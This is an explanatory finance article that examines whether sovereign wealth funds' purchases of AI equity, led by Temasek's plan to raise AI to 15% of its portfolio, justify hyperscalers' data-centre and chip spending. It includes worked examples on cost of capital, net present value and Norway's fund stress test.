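# Whether sovereign wealth funds' purchases of AI equity justify hyperscaler spending on data centres and chips

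## What Temasek argued and the terms needed to judge it

Sovereign wealth funds are investment funds or companies that governments own. Several are raising their holdings of AI companies. At the same time, four American technology companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are spending more than $700 billion a year, largely on data centres and chips. On 1 October 2026 Jane Atherton, North America head of the Singapore state investor Temasek, told a Reuters event in Boston that this spending did not concern her firm. According to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Temasek sees no concern over massive AI spending* (2026), Atherton said the companies paying for the build-out expect risk-adjusted returns as more customers adopt AI. Atherton also said that some of these companies have balance sheets among the strongest in the world.

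Risk-adjusting a return means comparing it with what investors could expect elsewhere for bearing the same risk. Eight per cent a year would be a good return on a loan to the Swiss government but a poor one on a start-up that will probably fail. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes, and a strong one shows plenty of cash and little debt for the company's size.

Alongside Atherton's remarks, Reuters reported that a bond sell-off and expectations of tighter monetary policy threatened the spending, because companies that borrow to build pay more when bond yields rise. Six days later, Temasek's chief executive, Dilhan Pillay, expressed a slightly different view from Atherton's. CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026) reports that he thought the money could go to a wider range of places. At the same conference, the American investor Ray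 Dalio warned of a "classic bubble".

### The state investors

The usual formal definition of a sovereign wealth fund comes from the *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code that the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds agreed in 2008. A government must own the fund, the fund must hold assets for financial ends, and its strategy must include foreign financial assets. The definition excludes ordinary state enterprises and the currency reserves of central banks. Under the code, a fund should also aim for the highest risk-adjusted financial return and disclose any other considerations that affect its decisions. Atherton's phrase is therefore standard for this type of investor.

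Temasek does not fit the definition neatly. Singapore's government set it up in 1974 to hold shares the state had owned directly, in a portfolio then worth S$354 million. Temasek's *FAQs* describe a commercial company that pays tax and funds new investments with dividends, the proceeds of sales and borrowed money. The government is the only shareholder. According to *Who manages the reserves?*, from Singapore's Ministry of Finance, it has no representative on the board and takes no part in investment decisions. In July 2026 Pillay put the portfolio at S$518 billion, or about US$400 billion. Temasek already holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of large AI models, and plans to raise AI from about 6% of the portfolio to as much as 15% by March 2031. Pillay said in Temasek's *CEO Address Video Transcript* (2026) that "for AI, it is all equity."

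People often confuse Temasek with GIC, Singapore's other large state investor, but the two make separate purchases. Temasek owns its investments, while GIC manages the government's reserves for a fee. GIC also has a different mandate, which is to protect and increase the reserves' international purchasing power. Singapore's Ministry of Finance calls it a fairly conservative investor, with most of its money in public markets. Over the 20 years to March 2026, its portfolio returned 3.4% a year above inflation.

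Temasek chooses the companies it invests in, whereas Norway's oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, holds most of its investments because they are in an index. The fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner, roughly $2 trillion, at the end of 2025. The Norwegian finance ministry picks a benchmark index, which is a set mix of securities, and an arm of the central bank called Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) invests the money close to it. According to NBIM's *Benchmark index*, the mix is 70% shares and 30% bonds, and the share part covered 7,397 listed companies in 44 countries at the end of 2025. The index weights those companies by market value, with adjustments by country, so the fund holds a great deal of Microsoft and Alphabet because they are very large. NBIM has some room to depart from the index, and its *Strategy 25 close out report* describes active elements in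 all its investment processes. But Norway's Ministry of Finance, in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the index.

### The hyperscalers and their accounts

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres, both for its own services and for cloud customers, who rent computing power instead of buying machines. Here the word means Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. The totals below exclude Oracle, which runs the same kind of business but has weaker finances.

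Hyperscalers buy land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, networking gear and, above all, servers filled with AI chips. Some of the chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from outside suppliers, and others are the companies' own designs, such as Google's TPUs. In *Follow the CAPEX*, for example, the technology investor Fitzgerald (2026) quotes Alphabet's management as saying that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% on data centres. Alphabet generally assigns the servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years, while the data centres have useful lives of seven to 40 years. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported a split of 60% to 40% for Alphabet's full-year plan, but it counted networking equipment with the buildings, so the two splits are not directly comparable.

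Judging whether a company should spend like this requires five accounting terms, some of which Microsoft's results illustrate. In *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*, the Chinese reporter 罗 (2026) gives Microsoft's cash capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 as $39.4 billion and its free cash flow as $18.6 billion. Its operating cash flow was the sum of the two, about $58 billion.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
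|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (capex) | Money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment | Microsoft's $39.4 billion in the quarter |
| Operating cash flow | Cash a business brings in from its operations, before capital spending | Microsoft's $58 billion or so |
| Free cash flow | Operating cash flow minus capital spending | Microsoft's $18.6 billion |
| Equity | Part-ownership of a company, with a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else | Temasek's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic |
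| Debt | Money a company must repay with interest, however its projects turn out | A $100 million bond at 5%, which costs the company $5 million a year until it repays the $100 million |

Free cash flow can be negative at a profitable company. Alphabet made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion because its operations brought in about $42.3 billion and its capital spending came to $51.4 billion. Profit can exceed free cash flow in such a quarter because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it will be in use, while the company pays the supplier much sooner. Alphabet's operating cash flow was also reduced by a European Commission fine and by purchases of inventory for the TPU systems it sells to others.

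### How much the four companies spend

The four hyperscalers together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Their guidance (their own forecasts to investors) is $720–740 billion for all of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range, company by company. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $200–225 billion for the final quarter.

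| Billions of dollars | 2026 guidance, as of January | 2026 guidance, as of October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 | 39.4 (cash only) |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| All four | about 640 | 720–740 | over 210 |

The figures in the last column add up to several billion dollars less than the total given, probably because of finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's cash figure omits the equipment it obtains through them. Estimates of total spending vary a good deal depending on what they include. In July the data company FactSet estimated hyperscaler spending for 2026 at nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns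 in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

All four companies raised their guidance over the year, though Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, and the analysts Reuters cited alongside Atherton's remarks expected hyperscalers to pass the same mark.

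### The argument, and what "justified" means

Atherton was answering a question about worry, not setting out a proof. Her two points become an argument for the spending once someone adds a third, that Temasek, a well-informed investor with a long horizon, is buying. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Informed state investors are buying shares in AI companies.
2. The data centres and chips will earn more than their cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require for funding them.
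3. The companies doing the spending can afford it.

So the spending is justified.

Premise 2 is stronger than what Atherton said. She reported that the companies *believe* the returns will come, but the argument works only if the returns are in fact likely. The companies give reasons for their belief. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, management tied the spending planned for 2026 to customer demand and to revenue growth it already saw across the business. Amazon's management believes its cloud division can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta, which has no cloud business of comparable size, has said that its AI investments will take longer to pay off than its established business does. On premise 3, Amazon's management told analysts in October that "We can fund this plan."

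The word "justified" in the conclusion is harder to pin down, because people use it for at least three different things.

Spending can be justified in the sense that it is *worth its cost*. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and the cash it will bring in over its life is worth $12 billion today after discounting at the cost of capital (a dollar received in 2032 is worth less than a dollar now). The project has a net present value of $2 billion, so building it makes the company richer. Premise 2 is this claim applied to the build-out as a whole.

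Spending can also be justified in the sense that it is *affordable*, meaning that the company can pay for it and still meet its other obligations, even if the revenue comes late or never comes. Premise 3 is about this sense. Affordable spending can still be wasteful. If a company with $100 billion in cash builds a $10 billion data centre that turns out to be worth $6 billion, it loses $4 billion but is in no danger of bankruptcy. A small company, by contrast, can find an excellent project and run out of money halfway through.

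The spending can also be *attractive to an outside shareholder*, which depends on the share price. Someone who buys Alphabet stock gets the search engine and YouTube along with the data centres, at a price set by other investors. If those investors have already priced in a gain of $5 billion from the data centre that adds $2 billion of value, the company was right to build it, but the new shareholder overpaid. Temasek's *Strategy* page describes a test of this kind. Its staff estimate what a company is worth, compare that with the market's valuation, and generally look for an expected return above a "risk-adjusted cost of capital", which they set higher for riskier investments. Premise 1 reports a purchase that passes this test.

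In each of these senses, we judge a project by its odds at the time of the decision, because luck can make a sensible project fail or a foolish one succeed. Singapore's Ministry of Finance accepts this about the state's own portfolio. It expects any large investor to make some losses, and it assesses its funds on their long-term performance rather than on single investments.

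## How much state money reaches data centres and chips

### Temasek's target

Temasek's plan for AI covers much more than data centres and chips. In its July 2026 results, Temasek named five areas it will invest in: energy and data centres, semiconductors, cloud providers, foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models), and AI applications with the software that supports them. 龙's *从250亿到750亿，淡马锡加速布局AI*, citing The Information, reports that Temasek has bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in 2026 it joined funding rounds for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new drugs.

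The 15% target is the top of a range that starts at 10%, according to Temasek's annual review. Both the target and the current 6% exclude any AI business inside the Singapore-based companies in which Temasek is a major shareholder. Those companies make up 43% of the portfolio and include the telecoms group Singtel, so any data centre Singtel owns does not count towards the target.

Three weeks before Temasek's results, The Information published figures showing a rise from $25 billion to $75 billion by 2030, or from 7% of the portfolio to 15%. The starting amounts agree, since 6% of Temasek's US$401 billion is about $24 billion. The end points differ more, because 15% of today's portfolio is only $60 billion. For $75 billion to be 15%, the portfolio would have to grow to $500 billion, or by about 4.5% a year until March 2031. That growth is modest for an investor whose returns averaged 7.5%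 a year in US dollars over the past decade, though Temasek pays part of its returns to the government as dividends.

The Information also reported that AI would make up nearly a quarter of Temasek's assets outside Singapore. This fits too, because if the Singapore companies stay at about 40% of the portfolio, 15% of the whole is 25% of the rest. Only the 7% starting share doesn't fit, and it may come from an older valuation of the portfolio.

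### What state investors spend worldwide

The most quoted global figure comes from Global SWF, a data firm that tracks state-owned investors. According to The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, these investors put $66 billion into "artificial intelligence and digitalisation" in 2025. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, led with $12.9 billion, followed by the Kuwait Investment Authority with $6 billion and the Qatar Investment Authority with $4 billion.

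Much of the $66 billion has little to do with AI, and some of it did not come from sovereign wealth funds. Despite its headline, Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* explains that Global SWF's "sovereign investors" include public pension funds, which accounted for about a third of state-owned investors' spending on deals of all kinds in 2025. A Khaleej Times article on GulfBase (2026) divides the "digitalisation" total into AI ($15.2 billion), data centres ($11.4 billion) and digital infrastructure, which includes fibre-optic cables, telecoms towers and space ventures. The first two total $26.6 billion, which leaves about $39 billion for digital infrastructure. Global SWF (2026) puts state-owned investors' spending on AI itself at $21 billion over six years, so they spent most of it in 2025.

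The figures for single funds are less certain. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* draws on the same Global SWF report but describes Kuwait's $6 billion as a five-year total. A five-year total seems more likely, because the business news service EnterpriseAM reports that Kuwait's fund invested only $6.5 billion across all sectors in 2025. If other funds' figures also span several years, $66 billion overstates what the funds spent in 2025.

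The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, an association of the funds, reports much smaller numbers. Its *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) puts funds' disclosed direct investments across all sectors at $36–75 billion a year between 2018 and 2025. Technology usually made up about a quarter of that, or very roughly $9–19 billion a year. In 2025 the association counted 23 deals in physical technology (data centres, hardware and their power supply) and 79 in digital technology. It warns that these labels now mean less than they did, because a company classed as software may spend the money it raises on data centres and chips.

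Other counts are far larger because they include other investors' money. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) lists 391 direct investments from July 2024 to December 2025, in deals worth $404 billion. Its editor, Javier Capapé, attributed about a third of that to AI, according to the Reuters story in Euronext's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities study finds*. But for most deals with several investors, the university records the whole transaction's value. When four state investors joined a $10 billion funding round for the data and AI company Databricks, it counted the full $10 billion, including whatever private investors paid. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) also uses total transaction values.

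Global SWF seems to count only a fund's own share of a joint deal. The Saudi Public Investment Fund joined a $55 billion purchase of the video games company Electronic Arts in 2025. Global SWF attributes about $29 billion of that to the fund, while IE University counts all $55 billion.

| Source | Period | Investors | Value counted | All sectors | AI or technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SWF | 2025 | Sovereign funds and public pension funds | Apparently the investor's share | $278 billion | $66 billion, including $15.2 billion for AI and $11.4 billion for data centres |
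| IFSWF | Each year, 2018–2025 | Sovereign funds | Disclosed direct investments | $36–75 billion | About a quarter |
| IE University | July 2024 to December 2025 | Sovereign funds | Usually the whole deal | $404 billion | About a third |
| S&P Global | 2025, to 17 December | Sovereign funds | The whole deal | $199.9 billion | No split |

Only partial figures are available for 2026. Gulf funds committed $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of the year, according to Global SWF data reported in Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026* (2026). Khan (2026), in *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments*, calls this a record for a first half. The total covers every sector, so the amount committed to AI must be smaller.

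All of these figures are gross, so they don't subtract what funds sell. Mubadala invested 143 billion dirhams (about $39 billion) in 2025 and took in 138 billion dirhams from its existing investments. If a fund sells a toll road and invests the proceeds in an AI company, that money is still new to AI. But record purchases don't mean that governments have put a record amount of new money into their funds.

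### Who receives the cash

How much of this money pays for equipment depends on who receives it. The company gets the cash when a fund buys new shares (a primary purchase), while the previous owner gets it when the fund buys existing shares (a secondary purchase).

If a state fund buys $1 billion of Microsoft shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the sellers, who might be pension funds or private savers, and Microsoft has no more to spend on data centres than before. Heavy buying can raise the share price, which would help Microsoft if it later sold new shares. An index fund such as Norway's buys shares in the hyperscalers this way. Listed shares also make up 63% of Temasek's global direct investments, the part of its portfolio that includes its AI stakes.

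These holdings could easily exceed the AI deals in the table. IFSWF notes that most of what sovereign funds own outside their direct investments is listed shares and passive holdings that it cannot observe. Technology companies, counting Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fund that tracks the index therefore has a lot of money in AI without having financed any servers.

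The same thing happens when an existing stake in an unlisted company changes hands. In February 2026 ST Telemedia, a company in Temasek's portfolio, sold its remaining 82% of the data-centre operator STT GDC to Singtel and the American investment firm KKR for S$6.6 billion. The money went to ST Telemedia, and the sale gave STT GDC no new buildings or machines. By contrast, Temasek describes an investment in 2020 as funding the construction of STT GDC's data centres.

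**New shares in AI labs.** AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, can raise money by selling new shares. The investors' money goes to the lab, and earlier shareholders then own a smaller percentage of a company with more cash. In February 2026 Singapore's GIC led a funding round in which Anthropic raised $30 billion from all participants, according to CFA Institute's *The rise of sovereign wealth funds in private markets* (2026). GIC and Qatar's fund had also taken part in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025.

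When a sovereign wealth fund buys new shares from an AI lab, the lab spends much of this money on computing power, often from machines that other companies own. Capacity grows if the lab's order leads a cloud company or developer to build something it would not have built otherwise, but not if the lab rents servers that would have stood idle or gone to another customer. If the fund buys existing shares from an employee or an early investor, the seller keeps the proceeds and the lab receives nothing.

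**Infrastructure vehicles.** Investors can pool their money in a vehicle that buys or builds data centres, such as the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Its members include Temasek, the Kuwait Investment Authority, MGX (an Abu Dhabi fund set up to invest in AI), Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock. CFA Institute reports the partnership's purchase of a controlling stake in Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion.

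The members put money into the partnership, the partnership buys the stake, and the sellers receive the cash, so the purchase itself does not pay for construction. Aligned's capacity grows only if its new owners then put in more money to build, or if Aligned builds with its own earnings or with loans. The $40 billion is a valuation of the company, and the partnership has private members too, so the figure is not the amount of state money involved.

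Other vehicles are set up to build data centres. In December 2025 the Qatar Investment Authority committed to a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to develop data-centre campuses, and in October 2024 GIC joined a $15 billion venture with the operator Equinix for large data centres in the United States. When such a vehicle develops a new site, its money goes to landowners, builders and equipment suppliers and adds capacity. But the announced totals in IE University's list cover whole ventures, and partners usually pay in over several years.

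A fund can also lend through **private credit**, which means loans that investment funds make directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond sale. When such a loan pays for a new data centre, the developer typically draws the money in stages as work proceeds, uses it to pay contractors and suppliers, and later repays the lender from rent. A loan can also replace an older one, in which case the money goes to the old lender and doesn't fund new construction.

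State funds invest heavily in private credit. EnterpriseAM reports $23.7 billion for the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and $20 billion for Mubadala, while Temasek wants to raise private credit from 2% of its portfolio to 5% by March 2031. These totals cover loans to all kinds of borrowers. In October 2025, for example, Mubadala formed a $1 billion partnership with Silver Rock Financial, a credit manager. That money adds data-centre capacity only if some of the companies that borrow it are building data centres. The Information names private credit for data centres as one destination for money like Temasek's, but the amount is unclear. Temasek's chief executive has said its AI investments are all equity, so any data-centre loans would probably fall outside the 15% target.

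### Eighteen days of spending

Temasek's AI holdings are worth about $24 billion today. If AI grew to 15% of the portfolio in five years and the whole portfolio stayed at $401 billion, those holdings would rise by $36 billion, to about $60 billion. The four hyperscalers' spending guidance for 2026 comes to about $2 billion a day, so Temasek's five-year increase equals about 18 days of their spending. Spread evenly, the increase is $7.2 billion a year, or about 1% of the four companies' 2026 guidance.

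The result does not depend much on the assumptions. If Temasek stops at 10%, the increase is $16 billion, or eight days of hyperscaler spending. If its portfolio grows to $500 billion and it reaches The Information's figure of $75 billion, the increase is $51 billion, still less than a month of spending.

Even these figures are generous, because the target is a share of the portfolio's value, so gains on shares Temasek already owns count towards it. If its current AI shares gained 10% a year for five years, they would be worth nearly $39 billion, and Temasek would need to buy only about $21 billion more to reach $60 billion. Some of that money would go to existing shareholders, and some to companies that make software or run taxi services.

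The sums are larger for state investors as a group, but still small compared with the build-out. The $26.6 billion that Global SWF recorded for AI and data centres in 2025 would cover about 13 days of hyperscaler spending at the 2026 rate. The $66 billion total, which includes telecoms towers, would cover 33 days. Gulf funds invested a record amount in the first half of 2026, and if all of it had gone into data centres, it would have covered 27 days.

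### Companies without a hyperscaler's cash flow

Comparing Microsoft with Temasek may miss where state money matters, because Microsoft does not need it. AI labs and young data-centre developers have no profits from search engines or office software to pay for their expansion. If private investors have already given such a company all they are willing to risk, a few billion dollars more from a state fund could determine whether it builds at all.

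An investment in a developer can support construction worth several times as much, because lenders usually want the owners to put in some money first. If lenders will finance 75% of a project, $1 billion of equity makes a $4 billion data centre possible. On those terms, Temasek's $36 billion would support $144 billion of construction, or 72 days of hyperscaler spending. Temasek has no plan to put all of that money into new data centres, but the same multiplier applies to any part it does put into them.

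IE University makes the strongest claim for the importance of state money. It says the largest AI funding rounds, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, "no longer close without sovereign capital", and that private venture capital and pension funds can no longer fund this market alone. Its data do show that sovereign funds concentrate on the biggest companies. They had invested in 62% of the private companies worth more than $50 billion, but only 7% of those worth $1–2 billion.

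A funding round that includes a state investor might have gone ahead without it, though, and the size of each investor's contribution is rarely public. Global SWF's figures allow a rough check. Three of the deals on IE University's list for 2025, involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Databricks, were worth $23.6 billion together. State-owned investors of all kinds put $15.2 billion into AI that year. Even if they had spent all of it on these three deals, other investors would have supplied more than a third of the money. Other investors' actual share must be higher, provided Global SWF classes all three as AI deals, because state investors also bought into other AI companies. Still, a lab that lost a quarter of a funding round would have to raise less, accept a lower price or find another investor.

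The case is better for Crusoe, a developer that uses stranded energy (power that is hard to bring to market) to run AI computing. Mubadala joined its $1.4 billion funding round in October 2025. The round would pay for less than a day of hyperscaler spending, but it is large for a company that must build before it can collect rent. MGX's $7 billion commitment to Stargate in January 2025 also came early. Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centres in the United States, with a stated budget of $500 billion. MGX's commitment is 1.4% of that budget, so it may have helped the project start but can pay for only a small part of it.

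The Aligned and STT GDC deals give the objection much less support. In both, the buyers paid existing owners for stakes in a company that already had data centres. The seller of STT GDC was state-owned, and KKR, a private firm, was willing to replace it alongside Singtel.

State money therefore probably affects how much some labs and independent developers can build, though the published figures are too coarse to show by how much. Its effect on the hyperscalers is mostly indirect, through what the labs pay them for computing.

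## Why a good investment for the fund can be a bad project for the company

A state fund that buys Alphabet shares wants a return on the price it paid for them, whereas Alphabet wants a return on the cost of its servers. Either purchase can go well while the other goes badly, so neither a large profit nor a loss on Temasek's AI shares would show whether the data centres were worth building.

### The company's test

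A company's cost of capital averages the returns that its shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the funding comes from each group:

cost of capital = (E/V) × s + (D/V) × i × (1 − t)

Here E is the market value of the shares, D is the debt, and V is their sum. Shareholders require a return of s and lenders charge interest of i. The formula includes the tax rate, t, because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit. If a company gets 90% of its funding from shares and 10% from debt, shareholders require 9.5%, lenders charge 5.5% and the tax rate is 21%, the cost of capital is 8.55% + 0.43%, or about 9%.

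Because no contract fixes the shareholders' rate, analysts have to estimate it, usually by adding a risk premium to the yield on safe government bonds. The right premium depends on the project, so a company with steady income from a search engine should not apply the search engine's rate to a data centre it rents to a start-up. If investors could get 14% elsewhere for the same risk, a project that earns 12% is a poor one, even at a company whose average cost of capital is 9%.

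Net present value turns this comparison into a sum of money. If a project costs C today and brings in X₁ after one year, X₂ after two years and so on, then at a cost of capital of r:

net present value = −C + X₁/(1 + r) + X₂/(1 + r)² + X₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers that bring in $17.8 billion a year after running costs and last six years, the useful life that Alphabet generally assigns to its own servers. The company collects $107 billion in total, but its investors could have earned 9% a year elsewhere, and discounted at that rate the cash is worth only about $80 billion today. The net present value is therefore about minus $20 billion, so the company loses value even though it gets back more dollars than it spent. If the servers brought in $29 billion a year instead, they would be worth $130 billion, and the company would gain $30 billion.

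### Temasek's test

Temasek sets a risk-adjusted cost of capital for each investment based on factors such as the industry and how the company finances itself, so the rate should vary a lot within the AI plan. Temasek expects "stable, lower-risk returns" from data centres and energy infrastructure, and high growth with high risk from young AI companies. It judges its own performance by comparing its total shareholder return (the growth of the portfolio, including the dividends it pays the government) with the weighted average of these rates.

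That return was 10.5% in the year to March 2026, according to Temasek's *Performance & Portfolio*. It averaged 4.6% a year over five years, 7.1% over ten and 6.8% over twenty, all in Singapore dollars. We can learn little about AI from these figures. Temasek attributes the latest year's result mainly to its listed Singapore companies and to profits on assets it sold, and the weak five-year figure to Chinese markets. It declined to disclose the size of its stakes in AI companies or how they had affected its performance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard in July 2026.

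A separate figure for AI would still need careful reading, because Temasek now values unlisted companies at market-based prices, using evidence such as their latest funding rounds. If another investor pays twice as much per share for a stake in an AI lab a year after Temasek bought in, Temasek can record a gain of about 100%, long before anyone knows whether the lab's computing power has earned back its cost.

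### One company at three prices

Suppose the company with the $100 billion project is worth $1,000 billion before it starts. If the project is worth only $80 billion, the company ends up worth $980 billion, and its managers have destroyed $20 billion of value. But a fund that bought shares when the market valued the company at $900 billion still gains about 9% once the market value rises to $980 billion.

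If the project is worth $130 billion, the company ends up worth $1,030 billion, and the managers were right to go ahead. But a fund that bought in at a valuation of $1,200 billion loses 14%.

| | Project worth $80 billion | Project worth $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value afterwards | $980 billion | $1,030 billion |
| Company's gain or loss on the project | −$20 billion | +$30 billion |
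| Return to a fund that bought at $900 billion | +9% | +14% |
| Return to a fund that bought at $1,000 billion | −2% | +3% |
| Return to a fund that bought at $1,200 billion | −18% | −14% |

The fund's return depends more on the price it pays than on the project. Replacing the bad project with the good one adds about five percentage points to the return of the fund that bought at $900 billion. Buying at $1,200 billion instead of $900 billion lowers a fund's return by more than 25 points with either project. The two tests give the same result only when the purchase price matches the company's value before the project.

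The fund may also own shares in the spending company's suppliers. During the year to March 2026 Temasek raised its stakes in Nvidia, Broadcom and ASML and bought into Lam Research, which all sell chips or the machines for making them. If $60 billion of the $100 billion goes to a chip supplier that keeps half of it as profit, the supplier makes $30 billion even if the servers lose money. A fund with 1% of both companies would then gain $300 million through the supplier and lose $200 million through the bad project. It would be $100 million ahead on spending that was a mistake for the company that paid for it, at least until that company stops ordering chips.

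### Losing 60% of a small holding

Funds and companies also differ in how much they can lose from one mistake. If AI made up 15% of Temasek's portfolio, the top of its target range, and those shares fell by 60%, the portfolio would lose 9% of its value (0.15 × 0.60). That would be about S$47 billion of today's S$518 billion, slightly less than the portfolio grew in the year to March 2026. With AI at its present 6%, the loss would be 3.6%.

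A diversified fund can therefore make investments that will probably fail. If an AI start-up has a 70% chance of becoming worthless and a 30% chance of becoming worth five times what the fund paid, the fund gets back 1.5 times its money on average. The purchase makes sense at 1% of a portfolio, even though a total loss is the most likely outcome. Temasek accepts "binary risks" of this kind in early-stage companies and limits them to 6% of its portfolio. A company that puts most of its cash into one project cannot spread its risk this way.

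The 9% figure leaves out any fall in the other 85% of the portfolio. Temasek's chief executive wants the companies in that 85% to adopt AI to stay competitive, so they could also suffer if AI does less for ordinary businesses than expected.

### Norway's stress test

*Stress testing*, published in January 2026 by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, estimates what a wider fall would cost the fund, based on its holdings at the end of 2025. In its "AI correction" scenario, AI spending fails to make the economy more productive. Investors then expect less growth and demand a higher return for holding shares. The losses spread beyond AI companies because people who have lost money on shares spend less and borrowing gets harder. Central banks step in and short-term interest rates fall, while long-term rates fall somewhat.

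To turn the story into numbers, NBIM decided how far each of five drivers of prices would move:

- dividend growth
- the equity risk premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds
- expected inflation
- real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation
- the term premium, which is the extra yield investors demand for lending over a long period

It drew on past crises, models and other evidence to set the size of each move. It then estimated how strongly each type of asset responds to the drivers, calculated what the assets would be worth in the scenario, and compared those values with current market prices.

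Small changes in these drivers can have a large effect on share prices. In the simplest model, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which dividends grow. If investors require 7% and dividends grow by 5% a year, the gap is 2 percentage points and the share is worth 50 times next year's dividend. If the required return rises to 8% and growth falls to 4%, the gap doubles to 4 points and the share's value halves to 25 times the dividend. These numbers are illustrative, not NBIM's own settings, but NBIM's result for shares is similar.

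| | Value at the end of 2025 (billion kroner) | Change | Change (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Real assets, such as property | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash and currency positions | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The loss is more than $700 billion, roughly what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. NBIM picks its scenarios partly for their severity and regards them as unlikely. It also applied the price changes of the 2008–09 financial crisis, the worst crisis in its simulations, to the same holdings. Shares fell by 41% and the fund by 30%, a smaller loss than in the AI correction.

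Most of this damage has to come from outside the technology sector. Technology made up 32.2% of the fund's shares in the first half of 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. With 70% of the fund in shares, even a 60% fall in technology shares alone would cost the fund about 14% of its value.

The bonds gain 10% only because interest rates fall in the scenario. An existing bond pays a fixed amount, so its value rises when new bonds pay less and falls when they pay more. If the bonds held their value instead, the fund would lose 38%. If they fell by 14.4%, as they do in NBIM's simulation of the 2022 rate rises, it would lose about 42%. Bonds lose money in all three other scenarios that NBIM tested in January.

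Something milder happened in the third quarter of 2026, when the fund lost 3.5% on its bonds and gained 0.5% on its shares, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). Euronews' *World’s largest wealth fund posts $30bn loss as rising rates hit bonds* (2026) attributes the loss to higher interest rates. If AI companies disappointed investors while inflation kept central banks from cutting rates, the fund would lose on shares and bonds together.

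A much smaller estimate of the fund's loss was still circulating in August 2026. In DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026), Javier Capapé of IE University said that NBIM's test of an AI correction showed a loss of around 18%. That figure comes from the previous year's edition of *Stress testing*, which used the holdings at the end of 2024 and had shares falling by 29% and bonds gaining 9%. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, confirms in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) that the 18% loss belongs to the 2024 scenario and the 35% loss to the 2025 scenario. On the $2.4 trillion that DW gives as the fund's value, an 18% loss would be about $430 billion and a 35% loss about $840 billion.

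The estimate nearly doubled mainly because NBIM assumed a worse crash. The fund held only 8% more in shares than a year earlier, but the assumed fall in their price was 53%, up from 29%. NBIM cited the growth of AI spending and its concentration in a few companies as reasons for the harsher scenario. Both years' estimates describe what would happen in a chosen scenario, not how likely that scenario is.

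### What patience can do

People often call sovereign wealth funds patient capital because the funds can hold an investment for decades without clients asking for their money back. This patience helps most when share prices fall further than the companies' prospects have. A fund that doesn't have to sell can wait for the price to recover and buy more in the meantime.

Norway has made such buying a rule. When shares drift too far below 70% of the benchmark, the fund sells bonds and buys shares. After the January scenario's losses, shares would make up only about 53% of its combined shares and bonds. To return to 70%, the fund would have to move roughly 2,300 billion kroner into shares at crash prices.

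Patience is much less useful when the expected profits have gone. Norges Bank calls permanent loss the most relevant financial risk for a long-term investor, and it names changes in expected earnings as one cause. The AI correction includes both a higher risk premium, because investors are frightened, and lower expected earnings. Prices can recover from the higher premium when the fear passes, but if AI turns out to earn less than investors expected, prices have no reason to return to their old level.

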